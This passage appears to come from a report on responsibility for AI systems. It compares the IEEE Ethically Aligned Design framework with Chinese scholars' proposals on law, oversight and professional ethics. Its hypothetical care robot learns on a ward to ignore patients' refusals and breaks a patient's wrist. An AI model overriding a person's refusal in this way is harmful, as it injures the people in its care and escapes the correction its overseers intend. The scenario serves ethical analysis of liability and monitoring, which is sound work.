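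IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* collects the public comments on the second version. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer, said self-regulation had failed in banking, car making and pharmaceuticals, and asked for independent checks. Emil Vlad, another engineer, wanted manufacturers to make systems as ethically neutral as possible and let users set the values, so that responsibility would pass to the user, as it does with a knife. But a care robot with a dial for "respect for refusal" is hardly neutral, because its maker has chosen the dial's range and default and decided that a manager may turn it down.

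The framework has since led to a formal standard, IEEE 7000 (2021), which sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. The association was still using the framework for teaching in 2023, in IEEE's primer for educators, *The Benefits of a Multidisciplinary Lens for Artificial Intelligence Systems Ethics*. The framework also had influence in China. Hou notes that the Chinese standards institute that proposed a "responsibility principle" for AI had consulted IEEE principles and the Asilomar principles, a list that AI researchers and others drew up in California in 2017. Yan and Ma give the Asilomar principles as a keyword.

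The comparison here between Yan's position and the IEEE framework is this report's own, since her abstracts do not make one. Both place responsibility on people, namely designers and operators in the framework and designers and users in Yan and Ma's account. The framework offers more guidance on choosing values than the abstracts do, since it includes general principles and a procedure for finding local norms. Yan's 2016 article adds a reason to expect disagreement even within one community, since an engineer and a patient can share a norm of safety and still judge the same machine differently.

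The IEEE framework and Yan and Ma's proposal differ most over enforcement. A company can ignore the IEEE framework unless a law or contract requires it to comply. Yan and Ma, by contrast, want better law, and Yan's 2019 article adds institutional safeguards. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, Liu, Yang and Gao (刘, 杨 and 高, 2021) similarly call for oversight that combines ethics, law and policy, widens in stages as AI advances, and leaves room for public debate. Professional ethics is probably the weakest part of Yan and Ma's proposal. As Wang observes of engineering ethics generally, it depends on individual judgement, is weakly enforced and is hard to extend across a large industry.

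### Responsibility for a machine that learns

Suppose the care robot keeps learning after delivery. On one ward, nurses often press "continue" when confused patients pull away, and over several months the robot learns to ignore resistance from anyone. It then breaks the wrist of a patient who fully understood what she was refusing. Nobody programmed the robot to ignore resistance, and no test before delivery would have revealed the problem.

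In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of difficulty a responsibility gap. Blaming someone for an outcome is fair only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The maker of a learning machine decides how it learns but does not fully control what it learns, and the operator may understand the machine even less. If neither could have predicted or prevented the injury, blaming either of them seems unfair, and blaming the robot makes no sense.

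Yan and Ma's proposals deal with much of this. The law can require the manufacturer to pay for the injury whether or not it was at fault, as many countries already do for defective products. It can also require the company to keep records and explain what happened. Neither duty depends on anyone having foreseen the injury.

Blame is harder to assign, but the argument for a gap is too quick, because people can be at fault for an outcome they could not foresee exactly. The engineers could have predicted that a robot learning on a ward might change how it responds to refusals, though not the particular habit it picked up, and they chose to let it learn without checking. The monitoring that Umbrello and van de Poel recommend would have given them a chance to notice the change. The nursing home may share the blame if its staff saw the change and did not report it.

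Even if the manufacturer had limited what the robot could learn, monitored it properly and withdrawn it at the first sign of trouble, an injury might still occur with nobody to blame. Medicine has similar cases, such as a rare side effect that no trial could have detected. Yan's approach does not close this part of the gap. It can ensure that someone compensates the patient and repairs the robot, which may satisfy a court but perhaps not her family.

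Spreading duties over many people also creates a risk, since each can blame the others. Luo and Li find this risk in driver assistance. They write that after accidents, Tesla has stressed that its system is only "Level 2", meaning that the driver must supervise it at all times. Yet the name "Autopilot" encourages drivers to trust the system too much, and people become less alert after using such systems for a long time. Both effects make it difficult for drivers to supervise the system as the law requires.

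Luo and Li explain this using philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek's ideas that a technology makes some things more noticeable and others less so, and that it invites some actions while discouraging others. They conclude that responsibility arises across a network of designers, users, technical systems and society, and assign tasks throughout it. Designers should assess in advance how a product will shape behaviour and should involve the people affected. Users should stay critical and report problems. Lawmakers and auditors should define and check everyone's duties, and the technology itself should be understandable, robust and open to human intervention.

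The most useful part of this account is its claim that designers must answer for the behaviour their product encourages in other people. If the care robot has a large "continue" button and a small stop switch behind the patient's chair, the designers are partly responsible for the nurses' habit of pressing "continue". Yan's division can easily accommodate this, since it concerns what people did when designing the robot.

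Luo and Li are less helpful to a patient who wants to know whom to hold responsible, because a network cannot apologise or pay damages. Umbrello and van de Poel's value of explicability includes the narrower demand that at least one accountable agent should understand how the system works. A manufacturer could meet this demand by naming, for each version of the robot, the person who approved its release and who reviews what it learns afterwards. That person would need the authority to take the robot off the ward, because otherwise the company would only have decided in advance whom to blame.
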